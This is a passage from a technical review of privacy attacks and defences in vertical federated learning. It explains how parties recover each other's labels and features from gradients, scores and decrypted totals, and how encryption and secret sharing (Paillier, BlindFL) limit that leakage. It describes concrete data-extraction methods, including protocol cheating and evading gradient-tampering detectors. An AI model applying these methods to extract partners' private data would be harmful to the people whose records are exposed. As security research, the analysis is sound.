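| Gradient inversion, batch of 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Gradient inversion, batch of 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| Passive model completion, 4 labels per class | 69.8% | 18.1% |
| Active model completion, 4 labels per class | 74.1% | 26.1% |

With a batch of 2,048, the search mislabels about 160 photographs on CIFAR-100 and 219 on CIFAR-10, although guessing is only a tenth as accurate on CIFAR-100. Model completion, which builds a classifier from a few labelled examples, is much weaker on CIFAR-100, even though the attacker has 400 labelled photographs instead of 40.

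Counting equations doesn't predict this rise, because CIFAR-100 has 99 unknowns per photograph and CIFAR-10 has nine, while the network is almost the same size. For a batch of 2,048, a standard ResNet-20 gives about 15 equations per unknown on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

Liu and colleagues suggest that more varied labels leave fewer possible combinations to search, which fits the example of the two identical embeddings. They call this explanation likely but did not test it.

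Another possible cause is that reading the largest entry of a guessed label vector can give the wrong class once the joint model is confident enough about the true one. If the entries are non-negative and sum to 1, this error becomes possible when the model gives the true class a probability of one half. An untrained model starts at that probability with two classes, but at 1% with a hundred. An experiment could test whether the advantage of having more classes disappears when the attacker reads the negative entry instead.

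Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall to a harder optimisation problem, but again don't test this. The number of classes can't fully explain the fall, because the attack recovered 99.9% of labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The NUS-WIDE attacker had a much smaller model, with 1,000 text features and a middle layer of 32 neurons, or about 35,000 parameters. With 81 classes, a batch of more than about 430 samples has more unknowns than this model has equations. A shortage of information could therefore also explain the fall.

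Testing small batches would distinguish the two explanations. If a batch has at most 32 samples with independent embeddings, the equations determine every label regardless of the number of classes, so any errors must come from the search.

ExPLoit, which trains a substitute for the hidden top model, recovered nearly 100% of labels on CIFAR-10 but 94% on CIFAR-100. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that larger inputs and more classes give the attack more parameters to learn, and they compare MNIST with CIFAR-100, which differ in both. Input size can't explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose inputs are the same size. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many examples of each class, and the experiments don't separate that from the number of classes.

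### Trying every assignment of labels

The number of classes most directly affects the Label Enumeration Attack, a clustering attack by Jiang and colleagues, because the attack simulates a first gradient for every way of assigning class names to clusters.

The clusters can be matched to n classes in n! ways, which is 6 for three classes, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. The retailer can rule out wrong matchings by comparing gradients after a single round instead of training each one fully, but it still has to simulate every matching once.

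Jiang and colleagues reduce the number of simulated models with a version called Binary-LEA, which assigns labels to two clusters at a time. For ten classes, it tries all 90 ordered pairs of labels on the first two clusters and keeps the best pair. Eight labels remain for the next two clusters, which gives 56 pairs, followed by 30, 12 and 2. The total is 190 simulated models, and it grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes. The drawback is that a wrong early choice uses up labels that later clusters need.

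On a desktop computer, Binary-LEA took 256 seconds for five classes, while the full search took 1,254 seconds. For ten classes, Binary-LEA took 82 minutes, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that the full search would take about three years.

Ten classes are a weaker obstacle than the three-year estimate suggests. The estimate assumes that the attacker simulates every assignment separately, which isn't necessary if the first round is a single gradient calculation. All the simulated models start from the same weights, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is linear in the labels. With n classes, the gradient for an assignment is therefore a sum of n pieces, one for each cluster under its assigned label, and there are only n² possible pieces. For ten classes, the attacker can calculate the 100 pieces and the inner products between them, then score all 3,628,800 assignments by adding stored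 numbers.

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of classes by using subsets of the MNIST digits. The attacker held 18 of the 28 rows of pixels in each image.

| Digits | Simulated models | Clustering accuracy | Attack, fixed top model | Attack, trained top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 93.0% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 26 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 190 | 88.7% | 94.0% | 82.8% |

When the number of digit classes rises from three to ten, the attack's accuracy falls by only about two percentage points with a fixed top model but by more than 15 with a trained one, although the clusters are the same in both cases. Occasionally assigning the wrong labels to clusters could explain the larger drop, since swapping the labels of two clusters lowers accuracy by about 20 points when there are ten equally common classes.

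Jiang and colleagues tested at most ten classes, and all their multi-class results come from MNIST, which is easy to cluster. The attack can also fail with only two classes if the clusters don't match the classes. For example, if the labels are odd and even digits, two clusters of similar-looking digits are unlikely to match them. The attacker could instead make ten clusters and try both labels on each, which gives only 1,024 possible assignments.

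### The label attacks compared

The table below starts from Kang and colleagues' 2022 classification, which lists residual reconstruction and direction scoring as two-class attacks. The equations for residual reconstruction can be solved for each class separately, and Jiang and colleagues list the attack as working for any number of classes. He and Chang have since extended direction scoring to more classes. Kang and colleagues' own experiments also applied several attacks to more types of model than their classification shows. ExPLoit is not in that classification. Jiang and colleagues list it as limited to two classes, but Kariyappa and Qureshi had already tested it on a hundred.

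| Attack | Model type | Classes | Gradient needed | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label inference | any with a fixed top model | 2 or more | per customer | none |
| Norm scoring | logistic regression, neural networks | 2 | per customer | none, but works best when one class is rare |
| Direction scoring | logistic regression, neural networks | 2, or more in He and Chang's version | per customer | which class is rarer, or one known customer |
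| Residual reconstruction | logistic regression | 2 or more | batch | none |
| Gradient inversion | any with a fixed top model | 2 or more | batch | none |
| Model completion | logistic regression, neural networks | 2 or more | none; uses the trained bottom model | a few labelled customers per class (none for logistic regression) |
| ExPLoit | split network with a trained top model | 2 or more | per customer | the share of customers in each class |
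| VFLRecon | neural networks | 2 or more | per customer, or batch if the system encrypts | complete records from every party |
| Label Enumeration Attack | logistic regression, neural networks | 2 or more (tested up to 10) | batch, first round only | none, but the attacker's features must cluster by class |

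## Can gradients also reveal another party's features?

Labels are a fairly easy target because each one takes only a few possible values. A customer's record may contain dozens of arbitrary numbers, such as income and account balances. The owner's model multiplies these numbers by private weights before other parties receive the result.

The amount of information that leaks depends on whether the attacker is a coordinating server, the bank or the retailer, because each sees different parts of the calculation.

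### A server that collects every party's gradients

In CAFE, an attack by Jin and colleagues, the server coordinating training has access to the model's parameters, every data holder's gradients and the list of records in each batch.

Ordinary gradient inversion works less well on large batches because the gradient has the same length however many samples go into it. As the batch grows, more wrong sets of data fit the gradient as well as the real data does. CAFE instead collects equations about the same samples from many different batches.

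Feature reconstruction starts at the network's first fully connected layer. For sample n, this layer multiplies a list of inputs aₙ by its weights and adds a constant, called a bias, to each output. Let δₙ be the gradient of sample n's loss with respect to those outputs.

The server first works out the individual δₙ. Each bias is the same for every sample, so its gradient is the sum of the δₙ in the batch divided by the batch size. For example, suppose there are three customers in batches of two, and for one output of the layer the δₙ sum to 0.1 for customers 1 and 2, 0.5 for customers 1 and 3, and −0.2 for customers 2 and 3. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 0.8, which is twice customer 1's value, so the three values are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. Jin and colleagues find the δₙ by gradient descent, and prove that this converges to the true values if the batch is smaller than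 the dataset and the model's parameters stay fixed.

The server then uses the gradients it knows to solve for the inputs. The gradient of the layer's weights is a sum of products of aₙ and δₙ, like the matrix equation used to recover labels in gradient inversion, where the retailer knew the inputs and solved for the gradients.

Jin and colleagues' proof requires the layer to have more outputs than the dataset has samples, and their experiments used 1,024 outputs and 800 samples. This condition is stricter than necessary, because while the model is fixed, the server can separate each customer's own weight gradient by the same additions and subtractions, then divide it by a non-zero entry of δₙ to get aₙ. If the network has only fully connected layers, aₙ is the raw record, and the attack needs no further steps.

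Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, so aₙ is a processed version of the picture. The server then makes up random images and adjusts them to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

- the gap between the simulated and real gradients
- a penalty on speckled images
- the gap between the recovered aₙ and those that the made-up images produce

Jin and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 10 points corresponds to a tenfold drop in mean squared error. On CIFAR-10 the full attack scored 31.8. It scored 12.5 without the aₙ term and 33.9 without the gradient term, so reconstruction quality depends mostly on recovering the layer's inputs.

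| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Linnaeus 5 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 28.0 |
| 40 | 31.8 | 43.2 | 33.2 |
| 100 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 29.2 |
| 40, best of five other attacks | 18.9 | 13.4 | 12.3 |

Larger batches did not protect the data. The server reconstructed all 800 images when they were split among four data holders, and splitting them among 16 instead made little difference.

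The assumption that the parameters stay fixed is a serious limitation. In normal training, the weights and the δₙ change at every step. For the same reason, a retailer cannot pool its equations for residuals from several steps. When Jin and colleagues ran the attack during training, the PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.2 at a learning rate of 0.0001 to 25.2 at 0.001. In an MNIST run with a learning rate of one millionth, the attack reached a PSNR of 20.7, but the joint model classified only 68% of test digits correctly, which is poor for that dataset. A server could freeze the model, but then the model would not train.

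Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, that a server rarely knows the data holders' parameters in practice. They consider a set-up where it does closer to horizontal federated learning.

### A bank that colludes with the coordinator

In some encrypted versions of vertical logistic regression, a third party called the coordinator holds the key and decrypts each party's gradient. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, studied what the bank can learn if the coordinator helps it. They consider such help realistic because trustworthy third parties are hard to find, and one of the participants often runs the coordinator for convenience.

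Their reverse multiplication attack needs the retailer's score for each customer, which the bank receives in encrypted form, and the retailer's gradients, which the coordinator decrypts. The gradients and the learning rate tell the bank how much the retailer's weights θ changed between two passes through the data. For a customer with features x, this gives

change in score = (change in θ) · x

The only unknown is x, the customer's features. Suppose the retailer has two features per customer. Between the first two passes, its weights change by (0.1, 0.2) and a customer's score rises by 0.5, so 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 0.5. Before the next pass, the weights change by (0.2, −0.1) and the score rises by 0.5 again, so 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ = 0.5. The only solution is x = (3, 1). The bank doesn't need to know the starting weights or what the retailer's data looks like.

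The attack needs as many independent weight changes as the retailer has features. Weng and colleagues trained models in FATE for 100 passes and checked this condition on three datasets. It held for credit records (10 retailer features) and vehicle silhouettes (9 features) when the batch size was below 500, and they conclude that the bank could then steal all of the retailer's data. It did not hold for breast-cancer measurements (20 features). They attribute this to sparse data, but many of these measurements, such as the radius and perimeter of the same cells, also nearly duplicate one another.

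### Why the bank alone can recover one feature but not two

Without the coordinator's help, the bank knows the retailer's scores but not its weights or gradients. Some protocols send the scores unencrypted. In others, the bank can solve its own batch gradient for the residuals if it meets the rank condition, then subtract its own score and the label. Hu and colleagues work out what the bank can learn from these scores in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*

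Suppose the retailer contributes a single feature, such as monthly spending, so that customer i's score is θxᵢ. Within a batch, θ is the same for everyone, so the ratio of two customers' scores equals the ratio of their spending. Later passes group the customers into different batches, so the bank can link the ratios across batches. With 20 batches per pass, five passes are enough to do this with high probability.

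The bank then finds the scale from how the scores change. Suppose the retailer always processes two customers together, with a learning rate of 1. Their first scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so if the first customer's feature is x, the second's is 2x. The bank knows their residuals, say 0.6 and −0.5. The retailer's gradient is therefore (0.6x − 0.5 × 2x)/2 = −0.2x. The update raises θ by 0.2x and the first customer's score by 0.2x². If the bank sees that score rise from 0.2 to 0.25, then x² = 0.25 and x is either 0.5 or −0.5.

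The bank can't determine the sign from the scores, because reversing the signs of θ and every xᵢ leaves every score unchanged. The bank may know that spending is never negative, but this doesn't help if the retailer has rescaled the feature so its average is zero.

With two or more features, there are infinitely many alternatives instead of two. A rotation Q preserves lengths and angles, so (Qθ) · (Qx) = θ · x for any θ and x. Suppose a second retailer's customers have features Qxᵢ instead of xᵢ, and its starting weights are Qθ₀ instead of θ₀.

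1. Its first scores are (Qθ₀) · (Qxᵢ) = θ₀ · xᵢ, the same as the real retailer's.
2. The bank therefore computes the same predictions and the same residuals rᵢ.
3. The second retailer's gradient is (1/b) Σᵢ rᵢQxᵢ. This is Qg, the rotated version of the real gradient g.
4. Its new weights are Qθ₀ − ηQg = Q(θ₀ − ηg) = Qθ₁, where η is the learning rate. These are the real retailer's new weights, rotated, so the next scores also match.

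The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the bank can never tell which retailer it is training with. For example, a customer with features (3, 1) and weights (0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.7. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives features (−1, 3) and weights (−0.1, 0.2), and the score is still 0.7. If the residual is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step changes the real weights to (0.05, 0.05) and the rotated weights to (−0.05, 0.05), and both give a new score of 0.2.

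The theorem assumes that the bank doesn't know the starting weights. Starting with all weights at zero, as many systems do, is also safe, because rotation leaves zero weights unchanged.

The coordinator's help matters because an attacker who sees the retailer's gradient g can tell the real data from a rotated copy, which would give the gradient Qg. The server in CAFE has the same advantage.

The scores may still reveal which customers have similar records. In each step, customer j's score changes by −(η/b) Σᵢ rᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ), and the bank knows everything in this formula except the products xᵢ · xⱼ, which indicate how similar the records are. With enough steps, it could in principle solve for those products. If it already knew the real features of enough customers, it could then undo the rotation for everyone else.

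*Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, extends the theorem to neural networks in which the retailer holds part of the first layer. Their proof holds even if the bank sends false gradients. They say it also covers Adam, a popular training algorithm, but Semenov and colleagues point out that it does not.

Adam scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's own past gradients, so its first step changes every weight by about the same amount. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating this gradient by 45 degrees gives about (1.4, 2.8), for which Adam's step is still proportional to (1, 1), while rotating the original step would give about (0, 1.4). The rotated retailer would therefore send different scores, and the proof fails. This doesn't give the bank an attack, and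 even under Adam, reordering the retailer's features or reversing their signs, together with the matching weights, leaves the scores unchanged.

### What the bank can do with some knowledge of the data

The rotation argument assumes that a rotated dataset is as plausible as the real one, but this is often false. If a feature records whether someone is married, its values are all 0 or 1, and a rotation would usually turn them into fractions.

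Ye and colleagues use this to recover binary features from the retailer's outputs, without using gradients. In their set-up, each number the retailer sends is a weighted sum of its features. If it sends at least as many numbers per customer as it has features, and its weights are independent, then each feature is also a weighted sum of the outputs, and the bank only has to find the right weights.

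To recover a binary feature, the bank picks as many customers as the retailer has features and tries every pattern of zeros and ones for them. Each pattern determines a set of weights, which the bank applies to all the other customers. If the resulting values are also all 0 or 1, the bank has almost certainly found a real feature.

Ye and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Their search doubles with each extra feature. The retailers in their six datasets had between 6 and 12 features, so there were at most 4,096 patterns to search. The attack recovered every binary feature, including credit-card holders' gender and patients' COVID symptoms. The bank may still have to work out what each recovered column means.

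Images also have structure that an attacker can use. Semenov and colleagues noticed that well-known attacks on images had succeeded against convolutional networks. A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels, so it cannot process a rotated copy of the data, in which every value mixes pixels from the whole picture. The rotation argument therefore doesn't protect these networks. They suggested giving the data holder dense layers instead, in which every input affects every output.

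One test used UnSplit, an attack in which the server searches for images and a copy of the data holder's model that together reproduce the outputs it received. The data holder's model had a single layer in that test.

| Dataset | Data holder's model | Error in outputs | Error in images | Joint model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | dense | 0.00000003 | 0.27 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.02 | 0.05 | 98.7% |
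| FashionMNIST | dense | 0.00004 | 0.19 | 88.3% |
| FashionMNIST | convolutional | 0.04 | 0.37 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | dense (MLP-Mixer) | 0.000006 | 1.40 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.004 | 0.06 | 93.6% |

With dense layers, the search matched the outputs almost perfectly but found the wrong images, as the theory predicts. The image errors for FashionMNIST suggest the opposite, which Semenov and colleagues attribute to differences in background pixels. They prefer FID, which compares the overall distributions of real and reconstructed images, but by that measure the convolutional model was slightly better protected on CIFAR-10. The dense model also lost four points of accuracy on that dataset.

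In the Feature-space Hijacking Attack, a malicious server with public images of the same kind as the private ones sends false gradients to steer the data holder's model. In tests, the attack reconstructed MNIST and FashionMNIST images from a convolutional model but failed completely on a dense one.

Dense layers still don't stop every attacker with prior knowledge. In *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a malicious bank has complete, labelled records for other people, a tenth as many as the training set. The bank uses them to train an encoder, which turns the kind of features the retailer holds into outputs, and a decoder, which turns outputs back into features. During joint training, it sends the retailer false gradients that push the retailer's model to imitate the encoder. The decoder can then estimate the retailer's features from its model's real outputs.

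The retailer may check for false gradients. Two detection methods, SplitGuard and Gradient Scrutinizer, test whether the gradients differ from each other as they would with real labels. URVFL evaded both because the network that generates its false gradients also classifies customers by label.

On credit-card records, URVFL's mean squared error was 0.42, and the hijacking attack's was 0.50 when no detection was running. Yao and colleagues standardised the features, so always guessing the average would score about 1. Both attacks therefore recovered a good deal, even though the retailer's model was made of dense layers. On the RT_IOT2022 dataset, URVFL's error was 1.38, no better than guessing the average.

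The bank in these tests also held half of the features, which may help to predict the other half. None of the six rival attacks makes that prediction from the bank's features alone, so it is hard to tell how much information came from the retailer's outputs.

### Can the retailer recover the bank's features?

Kang and colleagues judged it extremely hard to recover another party's features from gradients, but there is an exception for logistic regression. A retailer that has recovered the residuals and labels can work out the bank's scores, and Hu and colleagues note that it can then use the one-feature attack against the bank. If the bank contributes a single feature, the retailer learns its values up to sign. If the bank contributes more, the rotation argument applies to its features as it does to the retailer's, so they are protected in the same way.

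Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, tried to recover images from this position. They describe their attack, PASTA, as the first by a passive party on an active party's data, although VFLRecon had already reconstructed features in this way. PASTA's attacker has one half of each training image and wants the other. It knows the structure of the active party's bottom model and has complete, labelled images of the same kind, half as many as the training set. The attack has three steps:

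1. The attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to 100 numbers and expands them again. The input is one of the attacker's complete images with noise in place of the active party's half, and the network learns to output the original. This step uses no gradients.
2. During joint training, the attacker builds its own versions of the active party's bottom model and the top model. After each round of real training, it trains them on its complete images while keeping its own bottom model fixed. They learn to produce gradients like the real ones.
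3. The attacker trains a second network, called a U-Net, to improve the autoencoder's picture using the gradients from this imitation system. It then gives the U-Net the real gradients.

Liu and colleagues report two measures of image similarity, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, so lower is better. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

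| Reconstruction | CIFAR-10 SSIM | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | CelebA SSIM | CelebA LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only, no gradients | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.584 | 0.348 |
| U-Net with gradients, shallowest cut | 0.507 | 0.340 | 0.588 | 0.277 |
| U-Net with gradients, deepest cut | 0.501 | 0.346 | 0.584 | 0.278 |
| Autoencoder only, auxiliary images from another dataset | 0.508 | 0.401 | 0.460 | 0.449 |
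| U-Net with gradients, auxiliary images from another dataset | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.482 | 0.408 |

The abstract reports an SSIM of 0.5132 for PASTA on CIFAR-10, but the autoencoder achieved this score without gradients. Adding the U-Net and the gradients hardly changed SSIM but improved LPIPS by 15% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CelebA.

Even that improvement may not come from the gradients, because the last step also adds a U-Net that can sharpen the image by itself. Running the same U-Net without gradients would show whether they matter. Moving the cut deeper or using a different design for the imitation top model barely changed the scores. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is robust, but the scores would also barely change if the gradients contributed little.

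The attacker's own images mattered more than the U-Net and gradients. When the attacker used faces from a different collection, mostly seen from the front, the U-Net's LPIPS on CelebA worsened from 0.278 to 0.408, a change almost twice as large as the improvement that the U-Net and gradients had brought.

One half of a photograph predicts the other half well, but shopping records probably predict a borrower's income much less well. VFLRecon is better evidence that the joint training itself leaks features, because it was compared with a baseline that used nothing from that training.

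## Does encryption stop the attacks?

If the bank encrypts each customer's gradient, the sign test and the other attacks that read those gradients stop working. But in the usual encrypted protocol for logistic regression, each party still gets its own batch gradient unencrypted at every step, because it needs that gradient to update its weights. Residual reconstruction and gradient inversion need only this batch gradient from the bank.

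### What the usual protocol encrypts

Many protocols use the Paillier cryptosystem, a form of homomorphic encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt numbers and calculate with the encrypted values, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result. With the straight-line approximation to the sigmoid, the residual divides neatly between the parties:

1/2 + (u + v)/4 − y = u/4 + (1/2 + v/4 − y)

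The retailer knows u/4, and the bank knows everything in the brackets. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* sets out a version without a coordinator. The retailer obtains its gradient in five steps:

1. The bank calculates its part of each customer's residual, encrypts it with its own key and sends it to the retailer.
2. The retailer multiplies each encrypted number by that customer's features and adds up the results, which gives one encrypted total per feature.
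3. The retailer subtracts a random mask from each total and sends the masked totals to the bank.
4. The bank decrypts the masked totals and sends them back.
5. The retailer removes the masks, adds the contribution of its own part of the residuals and divides by the batch size.

The parties then swap roles, using the retailer's key, so that the bank gets its gradient too.

The two customers have features (1, 2) and (3, 1) and residuals 0.7 and −0.4. If the bank's parts of the residuals are 0.6 and −0.6 and the retailer's are 0.1 and 0.2, the encrypted totals are 0.6 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (3, 1) = (−1.2, 0.6). The retailer subtracts masks of 37 and −12, so the bank decrypts (−38.2, 12.6), from which it learns nothing useful. The retailer then adds the masks back, adds its own contribution of (0.7, 0.4) and gets (−0.5, 1). Half of that, (−0.25, 0.5), is the batch gradient.

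Neither party has seen the other's numbers for any single customer. But the retailer can now write r₁ + 3r₂ = −0.5 and 2r₁ + r₂ = 1, and the only solution is r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = −0.4. From the signs, the retailer can tell that the first customer repaid and the second defaulted.

Sending the retailer its updated weights instead of its gradient would not help. With ordinary gradient descent, the retailer could recover the gradient by subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by the learning rate, which it knows.

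### How much encryption gains

Kang and colleagues measured what the retailer can learn from each kind of information in logistic regression. An attacker who sees only the batch gradient and its own weights has the same information as a retailer using the protocol above, although they did not run an encrypted system. The table gives the leakage in AUC points above the baseline. For attacks on gradients, the baseline is guessing, so the maximum is 50 points.

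| What the retailer uses | Attack | Credit-card clients | Vehicle sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's gradient | Direct label inference | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Each customer's gradient | Direction scoring | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Each customer's gradient | Norm scoring | 46.9 | 5.6 |
| Batch gradient | Residual reconstruction | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| Batch gradient | Gradient inversion | 18.1 | 36.1 |
| Its own trained weights | Sigmoid applied to its own score | 21.8 | 41.7 |

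Hiding the individual gradients removes about two thirds of the leakage on the credit data, but only a quarter to a half on the vehicle data. An AUC 18 points above guessing means that, 68% of the time, the attack ranks a random defaulter above a random customer who repaid. Encryption would not reduce the leakage in a batch small enough for the equations to have only one solution.

Encrypting the messages does not solve the problem in the last row, because the retailer owns its trained weights in this protocol and can use them to score its customers. The joint model reached an AUC of 73.2 on the credit data and 95.1 on the vehicle data, or 23.2 and 45.1 points above guessing. If the baseline for the last row is also guessing, the retailer's part of the model predicts the labels almost as well as the joint model.

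### How a dishonest party gets more equations

A larger batch may not prevent reconstruction. The retailer has only one equation per feature if it follows the protocol, but Hu and colleagues showed that a party willing to break the protocol can obtain more equations through the decryption step.

The retailer invents extra columns of random numbers for its customers and computes encrypted totals for those columns too. Each total gives the retailer another equation in the same unknown residuals. The bank expects to decrypt only one number per real feature, so the retailer packs several totals into each encrypted number. They fit because a typical Paillier key can encrypt numbers of about 2,048 bits and one total needs about 64. The retailer then adds its usual mask, which also hides the extra totals from the bank.

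One encrypted number can hold 31 totals, so the largest batch that the retailer can solve grows about 31 times. A retailer with 20 features could handle 620 customers instead of 20. On the credit-card data, a retailer with 11 features would get 341 equations, enough for the batch size of 256. If the bank doesn't know how many features the retailer has, the retailer can claim to have more, which leaves hardly any limit on the batch size it can solve.

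The factor of 31 comes from the key length and the number format. Hu and colleagues did not test the packing itself. The bank could also make packing harder by agreeing on a maximum length for masked totals and refusing to return anything longer.

The bank can use the same trick against the retailer, whose scores are the unknowns in the bank's equations. If the retailer has two or more features, those scores don't identify them, as the rotation argument shows.

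### Encryption and VFLRecon

Zhu and colleagues tested VFLRecon, an attack that simulates the joint training on complete records, against neural networks with and without encryption. The encrypted versions ran on FATE.

| Dataset | Labels recovered, no encryption | Labels recovered, encryption | Feature error, no encryption | Feature error, encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive | 87% | 86% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
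| Criteo | 91% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Avazu | 89% | 88% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| BHI | 86% | 88% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 90% | 88% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Encryption changes label recovery by at most two percentage points, sometimes in the attacker's favour. The paper is inconsistent about which results used encryption, but the differences are too small for this to matter much. For Sensorless Drive, for example, a separate table gives 87% with encryption and 86% without.

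The lack of any effect is less surprising given what the system encrypts. In the scheme Zhu and colleagues describe, the retailer encrypts its outputs before sending them to the bank. The bank multiplies them by the weights of the top model's first layer, adds noise and returns the result. The retailer decrypts it and sends it back, and the bank removes the noise. The bank can then continue the calculation without seeing the retailer's outputs directly.

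Encrypting the outputs protects the retailer from the bank, but in the experiment the retailer is the attacker, and its record of each training step includes the cut-layer gradient. The results therefore show that this encryption does not stop a passive party from attacking, but they leave open whether VFLRecon would work against a system that also hides the cut-layer gradients.

### Training without revealing the gradient

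Attacks on the batch gradient fail if neither party ever sees it. Some designs achieve this with secret sharing, which splits a number into two random-looking pieces that add up to it. For example, 5 might become 37 and −32. Each party holds one piece, which reveals nothing without the other.

In the usual protocol, the bank returns the masked total to the retailer, but in a secret-shared design, the bank keeps it. For the gradient (−0.25, 0.5), the retailer might keep the random piece (37, −12), which leaves the bank with (−37.25, 12.5). The retailer's weights are also split into two pieces. Each party multiplies its piece of the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from its piece of the weights. The new pieces add up to the correct new weights, but neither party knows them.

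Kang and colleagues list which values the main designs for logistic regression and neural networks hide. The designs include the Baidu protocol, a 2017 protocol by Hardy and others that uses a coordinator, and CAESAR (2021) and BlindFL (2022), which both combine secret sharing with homomorphic encryption.

| Design | Retailer's outputs | Cut-layer gradients | Batch gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
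| Baidu | visible | hidden | visible | visible |
| Hardy and others | hidden | hidden | visible | visible |
| CAESAR | hidden | hidden | hidden | not listed as hidden |
| BlindFL | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The last column matters because a retailer that receives its trained weights can still apply a sigmoid to its own scores, even if the design hides every gradient.

*BlindFL* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind model completion) tested how much the retailer can predict in each case. When the retailer managed its own weights in logistic regression, it predicted the labels of new samples in the w8a dataset with an AUC of about 0.9, only 0.06 below the joint model. With BlindFL, it had only its random-looking piece of the weights, and its predictions were no better than guessing.

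A partial version of this defense splits the starting weights into two pieces but lets the retailer see its gradient and update its own piece. In experiments, the retailer could still predict the labels accurately, and making the bank's piece larger hardly helped. The bank's piece never changes, so everything the retailer's part of the model learns goes into the retailer's piece. Secret-sharing the weights is therefore not enough if the retailer can see the gradient.

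### What secret sharing still reveals

BlindFL doesn't hide everything from the bank. It computes the model's first layer jointly, and the bank receives the combined output of that layer,

Z = X_A W_A + X_B W_B

where X_A and W_A are the retailer's features and weights, and X_B and W_B are the bank's. The bank then runs the rest of the model in the clear, so it also sees the gradient with respect to Z. The design must hide the bank's own weights from the bank, because otherwise it could subtract X_B W_B and recover the retailer's output.

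Fu, Xue and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of retailer features are consistent with what the bank sees. Like the rotation argument, this doesn't protect the retailer from a bank that already knows something about the data. The protection is weaker still when the bank holds only labels, because X_B is then empty and Z is the retailer's output. If Z has at least as many numbers per customer as the retailer has features, the bank would have the information that Ye and colleagues used to recover binary features. BlindFL can also hide Z by computing the top model jointly, but Fu, Xue and colleagues concentrate on the version that reveals Z because it is faster and more common in practice.

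Their security proof covers one semi-honest party. It gives no guarantee against a party that cheats, as in Hu and colleagues' attack.

The design also replaces the retailer's own neural network with a share in the first layer, and all the later layers belong to the bank. This makes no difference for logistic regression, which has only one layer. Fu, Xue and colleagues report that the joint model performs about as well as one trained on pooled data.

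### What it costs in time and communication

Fu, Xue and colleagues timed BlindFL against SecureML, an older method that secret-shares the features as well as the weights. They used two servers with 96 processor cores and a 10-gigabit network. The table gives seconds per batch of 128 records, for the matrix multiplications only.

| Dataset | Features | Non-zero features per record | BlindFL | SecureML | SecureML with a trusted helper |
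|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 123 | 14 | 0.018 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| higgs | 28 | 28 | 0.066 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| news20 (20 classes) | 62,000 | 80 | 1.817 | over 1,800 | 0.364 |
| avazu-app | 1 million | 14 | 0.038 | out of memory | 4.727 |
| industrial advertising data | 10 million | 12 | 0.034 | out of memory | 47.083 |

BlindFL is fast on sparse data because each party keeps its own features and can skip the zeros. SecureML has to hide which values are zero, so it processes every value. With a helper, a third party that prepares random numbers in advance, SecureML is faster than BlindFL on the smaller datasets. The helper must not collude with anyone, and Fu, Xue and colleagues doubt that such a party exists in practice.

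At 0.038 seconds per batch, BlindFL takes a little over an hour for one pass through the 13 million training records of avazu-app, and about 11 hours for the ten passes used in the experiments. Ten passes through the industrial dataset's 100 million records would take about three days. These times are practical for a company that retrains its model occasionally, but they don't show how much slower BlindFL is than unencrypted training or the usual encrypted protocol. Kang and colleagues say that cryptographic methods can increase computation and communication by orders of magnitude, but they still prefer these methods for logistic regression when speed is not crucial.

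The extra communication comes partly from the encryption. A Paillier ciphertext is twice as long as the key, so with a 2,048-bit key a 64-bit number becomes 4,096 bits, or 64 times as long. For a batch of 256 customers with one residual each, the encrypted residuals take up 128 kilobytes instead of two.

Secret sharing increases the size of each number less than homomorphic encryption does, but it requires more exchanges. SecretFlow, another open-source framework, offers both methods for its regression models. According to its documentation, secret sharing is faster on a local or 10-gigabit network, while homomorphic encryption uses more processing power but suits slow connections better. Two separate companies are more likely to have a slow connection between them than the servers in the BlindFL tests.

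### What FATE decrypts today

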